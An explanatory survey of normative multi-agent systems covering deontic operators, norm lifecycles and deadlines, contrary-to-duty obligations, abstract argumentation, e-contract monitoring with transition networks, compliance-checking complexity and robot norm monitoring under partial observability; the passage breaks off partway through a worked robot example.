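# How normative multi-agent systems activate norms, check compliance and explain violations

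## The basic concepts of norms, violations and arguments

A normative multi-agent system is a group of software agents that share an environment and act under explicit norms, which are rules that oblige, forbid or permit something and that the agents are able to break. Research on these systems draws on deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), legal theory and the social sciences, and has been applied to business contracts, robots, traffic and computer games. Much of the work concerns when a norm applies to an agent, whether the agent has broken it, and how to resolve a dispute when someone claims an exception.

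### Agents and the systems they form

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) repeats Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings's 1995 definition of an agent as a system that is autonomous, reactive, proactive and socially able. An agent chooses its own actions, responds to changes around it, pursues goals without waiting for a prompt, and interacts with other agents. Several agents in one environment make a multi-agent system. Many of these systems are open, meaning agents come and go, different owners build them, and designers cannot assume that they share goals. A designer who cannot see inside the agents can still set norms for their behaviour.

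Researchers disagree about what makes a multi-agent system normative. Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013) set out three definitions in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*. One comes from the social sciences and stresses restrictions on behaviour that agents pass on to one another and that serve a social function. Another requires that agents can decide whether to follow explicitly represented norms, and that the system specifies how far agents may change those norms. The third draws on mechanism design, the part of game theory concerned with writing rules for self-interested players, and requires mechanisms that create, communicate and enforce norms and detect violations.

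All three leave agents able to disobey. This matters in practice because if a specification rules out illegal behaviour, the designer cannot state what should happen when it occurs anyway.

### Obligation, prohibition, permission

Deontic logic writes norms with three operators. Where p is a statement such as "the car is on the pavement", O p means that p is obligatory, F p that it is forbidden and P p that it is permitted. Each operator can define the others, as Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on norm-following agents, lays out (the sign ¬ means "not"):

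- F p amounts to O ¬p. To forbid parking on the pavement is to oblige drivers not to park there.
- P p amounts to ¬O ¬p. Something is permitted when there is no obligation to avoid it.
- O p amounts to ¬P ¬p. Something is obligatory when nobody has permission to omit it.

The equivalence for permission doesn't distinguish strong from weak permission, a difference that lawyers care about. Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets*, imagine a town whose mayor has expressly allowed residents to keep cats and has never thought about bobcats. Residents have a strong permission to keep cats, which an actual norm grants, but at most a weak permission to keep bobcats, which is only the absence of a ban. Exceptions to a norm are usually strong permissions, because lifting an explicit ban requires an explicit rule.

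Most norms carry a condition. O(p | q) reads "p is obligatory when q holds", and F(p | q) and P(p | q) work the same way. An unconditional norm is the special case in which q is always true. (Some authors, Calegari and colleagues among them, write the condition first.)

Obligations, prohibitions and permissions are regulative norms. Constitutive norms define what counts as what. In Alcaraz's example, taking an item from a shop and leaving without paying counts as stealing it, unless the person is the store's manager. The notation C(A, B | Y) means that in context Y the fact A counts as B. Here A is the brute fact that someone carried an unpaid item through the door, which a sensor can detect. The prohibition, F(theft), concerns B, an institutional fact that no sensor can detect. A monitor, a component that observes agents and reports whether they fulfil or violate norms, therefore needs both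 the constitutive norm and the prohibition to reach a verdict, and a mistake in either can make the verdict wrong. If the constitutive norm omits the exception for the manager, the monitor will report the manager for theft even though the prohibition is correct.

### The life of a norm with a deadline

Norms in a running system also need a beginning and an end. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, write a norm as four parts: a condition, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline and a sanction. One of their examples governs autonomous cars on a slow road:

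(inRoad; F(speedAbove15); firstHalfCompleted; €10,000)

The norm is inactive for a car that has not yet reached the road. When the car drives in, the condition becomes true and the norm becomes active, which the paper calls "detached". The prohibition then persists from state to state until something ends it. If the car exceeds 15 km/h in the first half of the road, it violates the norm and incurs the fine. If it reaches the halfway point without exceeding that speed, the norm expires and the car may then speed up.

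An obligation goes through the same stages as a prohibition, but an agent violates it by reaching the deadline without fulfilling it, whereas a prohibition can no longer be violated after its deadline. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), which studies agents learning norms in simulated games, gives the example of an obligation to pay a cleaner within the next 30 steps. Paying at step 12 fulfils the obligation and ends it. If the agent has not paid by the end of the 30 steps, it has violated the obligation.

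The 2018 paper gives no formal definition of violation. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021), in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, supply one for a trace, which is a finite sequence of states:

- An agent violates a prohibition if the condition holds in some state, the forbidden thing holds in that state or a later one, and the deadline holds in no state strictly between the two.
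- An agent violates an obligation if the condition holds in some state, the deadline holds in that state or a later one, and the required thing holds nowhere from the one state to the other, both included.

Temporal logic, a logic for statements about sequences of states, can express both conditions. A program can then check them in time proportional to the length of the trace. Other designs represent the stages as a transition network, a graph in which events lead from one stage to the next.

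In the road example, these definitions have effects that the writer of a norm might not expect. A trace that stops before the deadline contains no violation of an obligation, however little the agent has done to fulfil it. The speed limit would also continue to apply after its deadline at the halfway point, because inRoad is still true there and would activate the norm again. A fast car in the second half would therefore violate it. For the deadline to end the speed limit, the norm's condition has to be the moment of entering the road rather than the state of being in it.

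Dell'Anna and colleagues intend another norm from the 2018 paper, (inRoad; O(speedBelow50); outOfRoad; €5), to cover the whole drive. Under the 2021 definition, however, a single state below 50 km/h before the deadline satisfies the obligation, so a car that does 90 km/h nearly all the way and brakes to 40 just before the exit has complied.

### Punctual, achievement and maintenance obligations

Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, removes this ambiguity by sorting obligations by how long they are in force and for how much of that time the agent must satisfy them. His examples come from the Australian code on complaints to telephone companies.

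- A punctual obligation is in force at a single step, and the agent must satisfy it at that step. A supplier must acknowledge a complaint immediately when the customer makes it in person or by telephone.
- An achievement obligation is in force over an interval, and satisfying it once is enough. A supplier has two working days to acknowledge a complaint that arrives by email.
- A maintenance obligation is in force over an interval, and the agent must satisfy it at every step. While a complaint about a disputed amount remains unresolved, the supplier must not take credit management action over that amount.

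An agent violates an achievement obligation if the content holds at no step of the interval, and a maintenance obligation if the content does not hold at one or more steps. The speed norm above was intended as a maintenance obligation, but the formal definition makes it an achievement obligation. Maintenance obligations are often equivalent to prohibitions, as the telephone example shows. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* likewise states its maintenance norms as bans ("Don't empty the apple orchard") and its achievement norms as duties.

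A monitor's report should reflect when an obligation can be fulfilled and whether it survives a violation. Some achievement obligations are preemptive, meaning that the agent can satisfy them before they come into force. For example, Australian law requires certain reports on the movement of physical currency at any time before the movement. The obligation to acknowledge a complaint is not preemptive, because the complaint must arrive first. Other obligations, which Governatori calls perdurant, remain in force after they are violated. The supplier who misses the two-day limit has violated the deadline and must still acknowledge the complaint. In the account of Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, violation ends the norm, so a system built on it would need a separate rule to keep the duty in force. Governatori also allows for compensation, so a business process that breaks an obligation and then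 fulfils the penalty attached to it still counts as compliant.

### Active norms that do not bind

A norm can be active but not binding because an exception applies. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) uses a stock example from the literature: a person served a meal ought not to eat with their fingers, unless the meal is asparagus. Alcaraz's thesis defines terms for such cases. A norm is active when its condition, here that there is a meal, follows from the available facts. This norm is defeated if the meal is asparagus. Non-compliance is behaviour that does not match the norm, whether or not it is excused, and a violation is non-compliance with a norm that is active and undefeated.

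| Situation | Status of the norm | Eating with the fingers |
|---|---|---|
| No meal served | Inactive | No breach of any kind |
| Meal, not asparagus | Active, undefeated | Non-compliance and violation |
| Meal of asparagus | Active, defeated | Non-compliance without violation |

Many authors use "non-compliance" and "violation" interchangeably, and Alcaraz acknowledges that this is the more standard usage. Separating the two terms lets a monitor record both the departure from the norm and the excuse.

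An exception to a norm can be read in two ways. On the first reading, the obligation still stands but something weightier prevails over it. In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) discuss a dilemma named after Plato, in which a woman is due to meet a friend for dinner when her child needs to go to hospital. They write that she should go to the hospital and that she violates her obligation to the friend by doing so. On the second reading, the norm does not apply in the exceptional case, so nothing is violated. Alcaraz expresses this as (not q) → O p, which means that the obligation to do p arises only if the exception q cannot be derived from what is known. Defeasible deontic logic, whose rules can override one another, offers a way to reason with such norms.

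The choice of reading can change how many violations a monitor counts. Given an obligation O p, a permission P(¬p | q), and an agent that omits p while q holds, a monitor counts one violation if it treats the obligation as outweighed and none if it treats the obligation as not applying. The term "defeated norm" fits the second reading. Because of the "not" in Alcaraz's formula, the verdict also depends on what has been recorded. If nobody has recorded that the meal was asparagus, the exception cannot be derived and the diner is judged to have violated the norm.

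### Contrary-to-duty obligations

Some obligations come into force only because an agent has already violated another norm. Contracts are full of them, in the form of penalties, repairs and replacement of defective goods. The standard illustration is a set of rules for holiday cottages, which Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, state as follows:

1. Fences around the cottage are forbidden.
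2. Any fence that stands there all the same has to be white.
3. A cottage by the sea is allowed a fence.

Rule 2 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, and rule 3 is an exception. An owner by the sea who puts up a fence violates nothing, since rule 1 does not apply there. An owner inland who puts up a white fence complies with rule 2 but violates rule 1, and still owes any fine for having a fence.

Standard deontic logic, the best-known formal system in the field, cannot represent this. Hatschka and colleagues trace the trouble to a short derivation, which runs like this for an inland cottage with a fence:

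1. The ban gives O ¬fence.
2. There is a fence, so the second rule gives O(white fence).
3. A white fence is necessarily a fence. The logic has a rule that whatever an obligatory thing logically implies is obligatory too, which gives O fence.
4. An axiom of the logic excludes having both O fence and O ¬fence. The rules contradict each other.

In this logic, a contradiction of this kind implies that everything is obligatory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* reaches the same problem in a different way, using a set of seemingly harmless sentences that together make it obligatory to apologise and obligatory not to.

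Moving the operator to the front does not help. Suppose the second rule becomes O(fence → white), "it ought to be that if there is a fence, it is white". Any world without a fence satisfies this conditional, so the ban on fences already entails the rule. The ban also entails O(fence → black). The second rule therefore adds nothing to the ban, and nothing about colour follows when a fence goes up.

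The underlying problem is that standard deontic logic interprets "obligatory" as "true in every ideal world" and sorts worlds only into ideal and non-ideal. A world where an inland cottage has a white fence is non-ideal, and so is one where the fence is black, so the logic cannot rank one above the other. Calegari and colleagues argue that a contrary-to-duty obligation needs a scale on which one imperfect situation can be better than another. In this example, no fence is best, a white fence is worse, and a fence of another colour is worse still. O(white | fence) can then mean that the fence is white in the best of the worlds that have a fence, which is consistent with O ¬fence.

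Prakken and Sergot regard that ranking of worlds as necessary but insufficient. It does not by itself determine which ordinary duties still apply after one of them has been violated. In their example, one rule forbids offering cigarettes, and another requires a killer to offer the victim a cigarette first. If the best worlds with a killing can be best in any respect, the two rules are compatible. If those worlds must resemble the ideal ones as closely as the killing allows, the rules conflict, because the ban on offering cigarettes was meant to apply to killers too.

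Prakken and Sergot reject treating the white fence as one more exception to the ban, since violating a norm does not make it inapplicable, and the inland owner would then escape the fine. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013) distinguishes cancelling a norm from overshadowing it. In its version of the rules, which requires a white fence beside a cliff, the cliff cancels the ban, whereas an ordinary fence leads to a duty that only overshadows it. An inspector who sees a white fence but does not know whether there is a cliff therefore cannot tell whether the owner owes a penalty. More than a decade later, *A logic for default deontic reasoning* uses a version of the fence example, with owning a dog as the exception, to show that its calculus separates an overridden ban from a violated one.

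### Regimentation and enforcement

A designer who wants agents to respect a norm can either make violations impossible, which is called regimentation, or detect and sanction them, which is called enforcement. Andrighetto and colleagues compare a metro station, where a barrier keeps out anyone without a ticket, with a train, where passengers can board without one but risk meeting an inspector. They add that even the barrier only makes violation difficult, since a determined traveller can break it.

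Regimentation suits prohibitions on actions that the system can intercept. It works badly for obligations, because blocking actions cannot make an autonomous agent do something it has decided not to do. It also works badly when a norm concerns a physical condition rather than an action. Ghoroghi gives the example of a building where a program blocks heating commands that would break a temperature limit. A disturbance that the program's model leaves out can still push the room past the limit, so monitoring has to continue.

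Enforcement leaves agents their autonomy, but monitors miss violations and agents may find ways to block sanctions. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz observe that cutting the fine on their slow road from €10,000 to €5 would lead more cars to break the speed limit, which a designer might want if the limit turns out to be too strict. But Andrighetto and colleagues point to cases in which a financial penalty increased violations because it destroyed the moral motive to comply.

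Many systems attach a normative supervisor to the agent, a reasoning module that checks the agent's actions against a set of norms. The supervisor can implement regimentation by removing forbidden actions from the agent's options, or support enforcement by reporting violations and leaving the choice of action to the agent.

### Abstract argumentation

Exceptions can have exceptions, and the facts behind them can be in dispute. Formal argumentation is a way to settle such disagreements, and its most widely used form is Phan Minh Dung's abstract argumentation. An argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a relation that specifies which arguments attack which. The contents of the arguments do not affect the calculation of which ones are accepted.

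Alcaraz illustrates it with four arguments, a, b, c and d. Argument b attacks a, c attacks b, and d attacks both a and c. To give the letters some content, suppose the dispute is about a fence:

- a: the owner has violated the ban on fences.
- b: the cottage is by the sea, so the ban does not apply.
- c: the official map puts the cottage inland.
- d: a new survey corrects the map and puts the shore at the garden wall.

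The calculation starts by accepting the arguments that nothing attacks. Only d is unattacked, so d is in. Because d attacks a and c, both are out. The only attacker of b is c, which is out, so b is in too. Here d defends b, and b is said to be reinstated. Another round adds no arguments, so the accepted set is {b, d}, and the charge against the owner fails.

This set is the grounded extension. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. It defends an argument if every attacker of that argument is attacked by some member of the set. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible, and an admissible set that contains every argument it defends is complete. The grounded extension is the smallest complete set. In the example, {d} is admissible but not complete, because it defends b but doesn't contain it. The empty set is not complete either, because it defends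 d, which has no attackers. The grounded extension is therefore {b, d}. Algorithms find the grounded extension in polynomial time, so a supervisor can compute it even for fairly large graphs.

The procedure is cautious, so if two arguments attack each other and nothing else affects them, the grounded extension accepts neither. A system that must reach a verdict then needs another rule to break the tie. For graphs with mutual attacks or cycles, Alcaraz recommends the preferred semantics, which selects the largest admissible sets and may return more than one. When the grounded extension does decide a case, it also provides material for an explanation, since anyone can trace the attacks back from the rejected charge to the survey.

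### Reinforcement learning and labelled states

Several normative systems train their agents by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. In each state the agent picks an action, moves to a new state with some probability, and receives a number, the reward. The states, actions, probabilities and rewards form a Markov decision process. In a small example of Alcaraz's, one action has a 95% chance of leaving the agent in its current state and a 5% chance of moving it elsewhere, while another action returns it to the starting state and earns a reward of 5. A policy assigns an action to every state, and the aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. The usual method, Q-learning, estimates a Q-value for each state and action, which is the total the agent can expect if it takes that action now and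 acts optimally afterwards. After every step the algorithm moves the old estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus γ times the best Q-value available in the next state. The systems apply norms through labels, which are the propositions listed as true in each state of a labelled Markov decision process. One state might have the labels "dog" and "cold" and another none. Constitutive norms can turn these labels into institutional facts. A supervisor can then check, without access to the agent's learning process, whether a norm is active and whether the agent has violated it.

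## Monitoring electronic contracts with transition networks

When companies leave trading to software agents, neither side can inspect the other's program to see whether it will keep the contract, so each can only monitor what the other does. Sanjay Modgil and five colleagues proposed a general design for this monitoring in 2009, in *A Framework for Monitoring Agent-Based Normative Systems*. Modgil, Oren and colleagues gave the fullest account in the extended version of 2015, *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms*. They chose enforcement over regimentation because businesses are autonomous and may break a clause when that suits them.

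The main example comes from aircraft maintenance. An engine manufacturer has promised to supply an airline with working engines, and it hires service sites at airports to do the repairs. The airline may restrict where spare parts come from, and the manufacturer passes this restriction on to the service sites. In the example contract, the manufacturer is called Rolling Royce and the service site Heathhedge. Heathhedge must repair an engine within seven days of an order. It must not buy parts for the engine from the supplier Cmans, but may buy them from another supplier, Loylands.

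### The parts of a norm

Every norm in the framework has five parts, shown here for the repair clause.

| Part | What it specifies | Repair clause |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Obligation or permission | Obligation |
| Activation | What brings the norm into force | Heathhedge receives an order at time T to repair engine E |
| Condition | What the target must achieve or keep true | Heathhedge has repaired E, or less than seven days have passed since T |
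| Expiration | What ends the norm | Heathhedge has repaired E, or seven days have passed since T |
| Target | Who has to comply | Heathhedge |

"Condition" here means the content of the norm, whereas Dell'Anna and colleagues use the word for what activates the norm. Prohibitions have no separate type, so the ban on Cmans is an obligation to place no order there.

The second half of the repair condition looks odd, since nobody can oblige Heathhedge to stop time from passing, but it keeps the condition true while Heathhedge still has time. The obligation is violated only when both halves are false, meaning the week is over and the engine is still broken.

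### From clause to network

A program called a mapper turns each norm into a graph with five nodes: abstract, activated, violated, not violated and expired. The parts of the norm supply the labels on the arcs:

- The activation labels the arc from abstract to activated.
- The condition labels the arcs that lead into "not violated", from either "activated" or "violated".
- The negation of the condition labels the arcs that lead into "violated", from either "activated" or "not violated".
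- The expiration labels the arcs from "violated" and "not violated" to "expired".

Modgil and colleagues compare these graphs to augmented transition networks, which are used in language processing and in which the label on an arc can itself be a network. Their labels are simpler, consisting of statements that an observer can report as true or false. Where part of a norm lists alternatives, each alternative gets its own arc. For example, a purchasing contract may give a buyer seven days after being told that the goods are in stock either to cancel the order or to accept it and have the finance department pay. Negating that condition produces two arcs into "violated". The monitor crosses one if the seven days pass with neither a cancellation nor an acceptance, and the other if they pass with neither a cancellation nor a payment. The arc it crosses therefore serves as a rudimentary explanation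 of the violation.

Each statement in a label also includes the name of the observer who may report it. One monitor can serve several contracts with the same activating event, and it uses the observer's name to determine which network to move. Even the time of day has an observer, which in one example is a calendar service.

### The repair clause, step by step

In the prototype one minute stands for one day, and the order arrives at 13.00.

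1. Before the order, the network for the repair clause is in its abstract node.
2. At 13.00 the observer reports that Heathhedge has received an order to repair engine1. The monitor copies the network, fills in the engine and the time, moves the copy to "activated" and reports that the norm is in force. The original stays abstract, ready for the next order, so several repairs can run in parallel.
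3. At the next tick of the clock the deadline of 13.07 is still ahead. The condition is true, and the copy moves to "not violated".
4. If the observer reports at 13.04 that Heathhedge has sent a message announcing the repair, the copy moves to "expired". Because it came from "not violated", the monitor reports that the obligation has expired and that Heathhedge has fulfilled it.
5. If no such message has come by 13.08, the copy moves to "violated" and from there to "expired", and the monitor reports a violation.

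At 13.08 the labels on two arcs are true at once, because the passing of the deadline both breaks the obligation and ends it. The monitor has to check the arc to "violated" first. If it moved directly to "expired", it would record the broken obligation as fulfilled. It also has to stop after the first move in each pass. The published pseudocode, read literally, continues to test the expiry arc in the same pass and would then notify the manager only of the expiry.

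For a maintenance obligation, such as the duty to drive on the left, the copy moves through the same graph differently. It switches between "violated" and "not violated" as the driver changes sides, until the journey ends.

After a violation, the monitor tells a manager agent which norm the target has broken, and the manager imposes the sanction. The contract's network for that order is then finished, so the contract needs another norm to make the repair duty perdurant or to add a penalty. Because the networks do not refer to one another, that norm's activation condition would have to repeat the observations that made up the violation, namely an order followed by seven days without a repair.

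The handling of exceptions has a similar gap. The purchasing contract releases the buyer if the supplier goes bankrupt. Modgil and colleagues put this exception in the expiration because the supplier may go bankrupt after the norm becomes active, when an exception in the activation would be too late. But none of the five nodes represents a norm defeated by an exception, and the monitor treats every move from "not violated" to "expired" as fulfilment. If the supplier went bankrupt on the third day, the monitor would report that the buyer had fulfilled an obligation to cancel or pay, even though the buyer had done neither.

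### Why the parties must agree on observers

The framework divides the work among observers, monitors and managers. Observers report whether particular statements are true and draw no conclusions from them. An observer can be a bank, a website, a person or another program. Monitors match the observers' reports to the networks and determine the status of each norm, and managers apply sanctions.

Before monitoring starts, the parties have to agree on which observations count as fulfilment or violation, and on whom they trust to report them. A poor choice lets either party to the purchasing contract cheat. If payment counts as made when the buyer's finance department says it has paid, the department can send that message, keep the money and avoid the sanction. If payment counts as made when the supplier reports money in its account, the supplier can take the money, stay silent and have the buyer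 punished. The parties can prevent both by agreeing that payment counts as made when the money is in the account, as reported by the bank, which gains from neither deception. This agreement is a constitutive norm, and a record of it makes it harder for the loser to contest the sanction in court.

*Monitoring and Explanation of Contract Execution* (Meneguzzi, Miles and colleagues, 2009), a study of the same aerospace case, says that trusted observers provide only "some measure of assurance" that reported violations match real ones. An observer may collude with one of the parties. Modgil and colleagues suggest placing observers and monitors under norms of their own, with sanctions for false reports. In their example, an eBay buyer has more reason to trust reports from PayPal, which eBay then owned, if such norms also govern PayPal's conduct.

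The repair clause itself uses a poor observation, as Modgil and colleagues point out. Heathhedge's message that it has repaired the engine counts as fulfilment, so Heathhedge can escape the sanction by sending the message and leaving the engine alone. The prototype is also exposed to error in the other direction. It treats an event as not having happened unless an observer reports it, and if a true repair message went missing, Heathhedge would be in violation on paper. (Monitoring with missing observations is a problem of its own, which the next case takes up.)

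### What the prototype showed

Modgil and colleagues built the contract parties, an observer and a monitor as agents in AgentSpeak(L), a programming language for agents, and ran four scenarios. In the first two, Heathhedge met or missed the repair deadline. In the third, it ordered a bearing from Cmans, and the monitor reported a violation of the ban. In the fourth, it ordered the bearing from Loylands, and the monitor reported that Heathhedge had used its permission. A graphical display replaced the manager, so the prototype reported violations but did not punish them.

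The four runs show that the mapping from clauses to networks works for an obligation with a deadline, a prohibition and a permission, but they do not test performance. Modgil and colleagues call their handling of parallel norms scalable but give no running times, error rates or figures for large numbers of contracts. The runs also did not test the arrangements for trust, which take up much of the design, because a single observer saw every message and reported it correctly.

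### Event calculus and production rules

Some monitors track a norm's status with the event calculus instead of a graph. The event calculus is a logic that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot devised for facts that change over time. Its rules specify which events make a fact true or false, so a program can work out what was true at any moment from a list of time-stamped events. In *Run-time Verification of MSMAS Norms Using Event Calculus*, Elakehal, Montali and Padget treat a norm's status as such a fact, which can be pending, satisfied or violated. MSMAS is their method for designing business systems made of agents.

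An online shop serves as the test case. The seller must register each order, the customer may pay online or by cheque but not both, and the seller must ship the goods within 480 time units of payment. In the first of two recorded runs, the customer orders at time 21, the seller registers the order at 30, the customer pays online at 32, and the seller ships at 180. The monitor finds every norm satisfied. In the second run, the customer pays online at 32 and again by cheque at 50, and the seller never registers the order and ships at 600. The monitor finds violations of the rule against double payment, the shipping deadline and the duty to register.

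These verdicts depend on details of the rules. The duty to register has no deadline, so it could stay pending forever, and only the end of the recording turns it into a violation. The shipping deadline for the online payment passed at about time 512, but in this logic a status changes only when an event occurs, and the next event in the recording is the late shipment at 600. A live monitor would need regular clock events to raise the alarm at 512. The contract monitor gets these from its one-second tick. Elakehal and colleagues also make "violated" a permanent status, which suits a missed deadline better than a driver who strays to the right and comes back.

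A second approach uses production rules, whose left-hand side is matched against a database and whose right-hand side changes the database if the match succeeds. *A Framework for Monitoring Norms Based on Semantic Technologies* (Sterpetti, 2021), a master's thesis, builds a monitor on T-Norm, a model by Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti. The standard example is a city zone that charges drivers for entry. When a car enters, one rule creates a record that its owner must pay six euros within 24 hours. Another rule marks that obligation as fulfilled when the owner pays for that entry. If the deadline passes first, the system marks the obligation as violated. Because each record is tied to a particular entry, a driver who enters on Monday evening and again on Tuesday morning owes two payments, and the system can match each payment to its entry. A prohibition has the same form with the outcomes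 swapped.

T-Norm deals with exceptions more carefully than the contract networks do, and distinguishes three types:

- An exception can stop the norm from activating. An ambulance enters the zone and no debt arises.
- An exception can excuse a particular act under an active norm. The police close a crime scene to everyone, and an officer who then walks in commits no violation.
- An outside event can suspend a norm that is already active. A person in quarantine must stay at home, but may leave if the house catches fire. The exception applies only if the person has not yet broken quarantine, so leaving an hour before the fire remains a violation.

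A designer can add an exception later as a separate rule, as long as the original norm already checks for exceptions. Sterpetti also lists time limits among the model's innovations, although the seven-day repair clause included a time limit years earlier.

The database in Sterpetti's system uses OWL, a standard language for describing categories and relations, which lets a reasoning program add facts that nobody entered. For instance, if a camera detects a quarantined person in the street, the program can infer that the person is not at home. However, OWL treats whatever is absent from the database as unknown, while a monitor often has to conclude from the absence of a payment that the driver has not paid. Production rules can draw that conclusion. The rules can use what the OWL program infers, but their own conclusions are not immediately available to the OWL program, so Sterpetti's system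 copies them back into the database afterwards.

### Norms that depend on a normative state

In all of these monitors, a norm's status records what an agent has done but does not affect which actions are open to the agent next. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2016) uses a stored state to decide what is allowed. Its dynamic normative system consists of a set Q of normative states, an initial state q₀ and two functions. The first, δₙ(s, q), gives the actions that are forbidden when the environment is in state s and the norms are in state q. The second, δᵤ(q, s), gives the next normative state after the environment reaches s. A static system is the special case with only one normative state, so a given environment state always brings the same prohibitions.

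Huang and colleagues prove that static systems are sometimes too weak. For example, a producer makes one item at a time, and two customers keep asking for it. When both requests are waiting, a static norm can forbid serving the first customer, forbid serving the second, or forbid neither. Under either ban, one customer never gets anything. With no ban, the producer can serve the same customer every time, so no static norm can guarantee that every request is eventually met. A dynamic system can guarantee this with a counter that records whose turn it is and moves on after each round. The prohibition then changes even though the environment looks the same each time both customers are waiting. A queue of requests also works.

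This extra power makes norms harder to design automatically. Deciding whether some set of norms achieves a given objective is NP-complete for static systems and EXPTIME-complete for dynamic ones, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the system. The same result limits the memory required, since an exponential number of normative states is always enough.

The design also leaves nothing to monitor, because it regiments its prohibitions. For future work, Huang and colleagues suggest a softer version in which each action has a cost that depends on both states. That version would again need what the contract framework calls observers, because someone would have to establish what an agent had done before imposing the cost.

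### Checking a process before it runs

A company can also check in advance whether a business process can break a rule. To do this, it models the tasks in the process, their order, the choices between them and which tasks can run in parallel. The process is fully compliant if every possible run satisfies all the obligations, partially compliant if at least one run does, and non-compliant if none does.

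In *Business Process Regulatory Compliance is Hard* (2015), Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen established how difficult these questions are. They considered only structured processes, which have no loops and whose blocks of choices and parallel tasks are properly nested. Of 604 processes in a collection of reference models from the software company SAP, 406 have this form. In the paper, each task has a list of facts that are true after it. Each obligation has a trigger, a deadline and a content, and is either an achievement or a maintenance obligation.

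Checking one run is easy, as it is for the traces that Dell'Anna and colleagues check. The time needed grows with the product of the number of tasks, the number of obligations and the time it takes to evaluate a formula. Checking every run is harder because there can be so many. Ten parallel tasks can occur in 3,628,800 different orders, and ten successive choices between two tasks give 1,024 combinations.

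A cleverer method might avoid going through the runs one at a time, but Colombo Tosatto and colleagues prove that partial compliance is NP-complete. A fast general method for it would therefore yield fast methods for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Their proof translates a well-known hard puzzle into a compliance question. The puzzle is to find a route through a network of points that visits each point exactly once:

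1. Make one task for each point and let all the tasks run in parallel, so that every order of tasks is a possible route.
2. Wherever no road leads from point i to point j, add an obligation that task j must not come immediately after task i.
3. Add a dummy task at the end, so that the last point on the route needs no successor.

A run that satisfies all the obligations is a valid route, and every valid route gives such a run. A fast test for partial compliance would therefore also be a fast way to tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

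Full compliance is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-completeness for problems in which a counterexample is quick to check. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is true under every assignment of true and false to its variables. For each variable, the process contains a choice between a task that makes it true and a task that makes it false. A final task then triggers one obligation, whose content is the formula. The process is fully compliant exactly when the formula is always true. Non-compliance is also coNP-complete, since it is the opposite of partial compliance.

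The two proofs rely on different features of norms. The proof for full compliance needs only one obligation, but that obligation contains an arbitrary formula. *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest, 2020) shows that full compliance of a structured process can be checked in polynomial time if triggers, deadlines and contents are all single facts or their negations. The proof for partial compliance already uses single facts as triggers and contents, and its difficulty comes from having many obligations at once. A program can check full compliance one obligation at a time, by looking for a run that breaks that obligation. For partial compliance, it has to find one run that satisfies all the obligations, and a run that satisfies one may break another.

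The 2015 proofs leave out features of real contracts such as loops, compensation for violations, and duties that survive a missed deadline. Adding these features cannot make the general problem easier. Some earlier tools gained speed by approximation. One merges the facts from alternative branches, so it loses information about which branch the process took. It also ignores the different orders in which parallel tasks can interleave.

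A run-time monitor avoids this difficulty because it checks only the run that is taking place, but it reports a violation only after the agent has committed it. Checking the design in advance can remove the violation, but only if the agents follow the model, and a service site that belongs to another company may not. MSMAS uses its norms first to check a design and then to monitor the running system.

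In *Compliance Monitoring in Business Processes*, Ly, Maggi and colleagues include predicting possible violations among the tasks of monitoring. Modgil and colleagues sketch how their networks could do this with extra nodes for states of danger. If Loylands replied that a part was out of stock, the monitor would move the repair clause to a danger node and warn Heathhedge, which might otherwise miss the deadline or turn to Cmans. Modgil and colleagues propose to find such warning signs by studying the events that preceded past violations, but the prototype does not include them.

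## Monitoring robots whose actions are only partly observed

The contract monitor treated unreported events as not having happened. The monitor in Criado and Such's *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) instead treats whatever it has not observed as unknown, and tries to infer the missing actions from the ones it did observe. Criado and Such argue that such gaps are normal because speed cameras are expensive, so traffic authorities install only a few, and because authorities may see money laundering but not the black-market deals that preceded it.

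### A norm for robots in an office building

In their example, three robots (r1, r2 and r3) answer requests in six offices (a to f) connected by corridors. To prevent collisions, a norm forbids robots to move into an office where there is already another robot. Criado and Such write a norm as a triple of modality, condition and action:

(F, in(R1, L2), move(R2, L1, L2))

The capital letters R and L are variables for robots and offices. When some robot R1 is in office L2, no other robot R2 may move there from any office L1. To instantiate the norm in a given state, the monitor looks for values of the variables that make the condition true in that state. At the start r1 is in a, r2 in d and r3 in e, which gives three instances:

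- F move(R2, L1, a)
- F move(R2, L1, d)
- F move(R2, L1, e)

R2 and L1 remain open, so each ban applies to any robot coming from any office. Robots may enter the other three offices, which are empty.

The norm's instances depend on where the robots are before they move, so a robot violates the norm if it enters an office just as the occupant leaves. Two robots that enter an empty office at the same moment do not violate it, although they may well collide.

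### Inferring a missed move

Cameras cover only the corridors between a and b, b and c, and b and f. The robots make two rounds of moves:

| Robot | Start | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | a | to b (recorded) | to c (recorded) |
| r2 | d | to a (missed) | to e (missed) |
| r3 | e | to a (missed) | to b (recorded) |

In the first round r2 and r3 both violate the norm, because r1 was in a when they set off for it. A monitor that relies on the recordings alone finds neither violation. The monitor of Criado and Such can reconstruct r3's move as follows:

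1. At the start r3 was in e. Corridors lead from e to a, d and f, so r3 had three possible moves.
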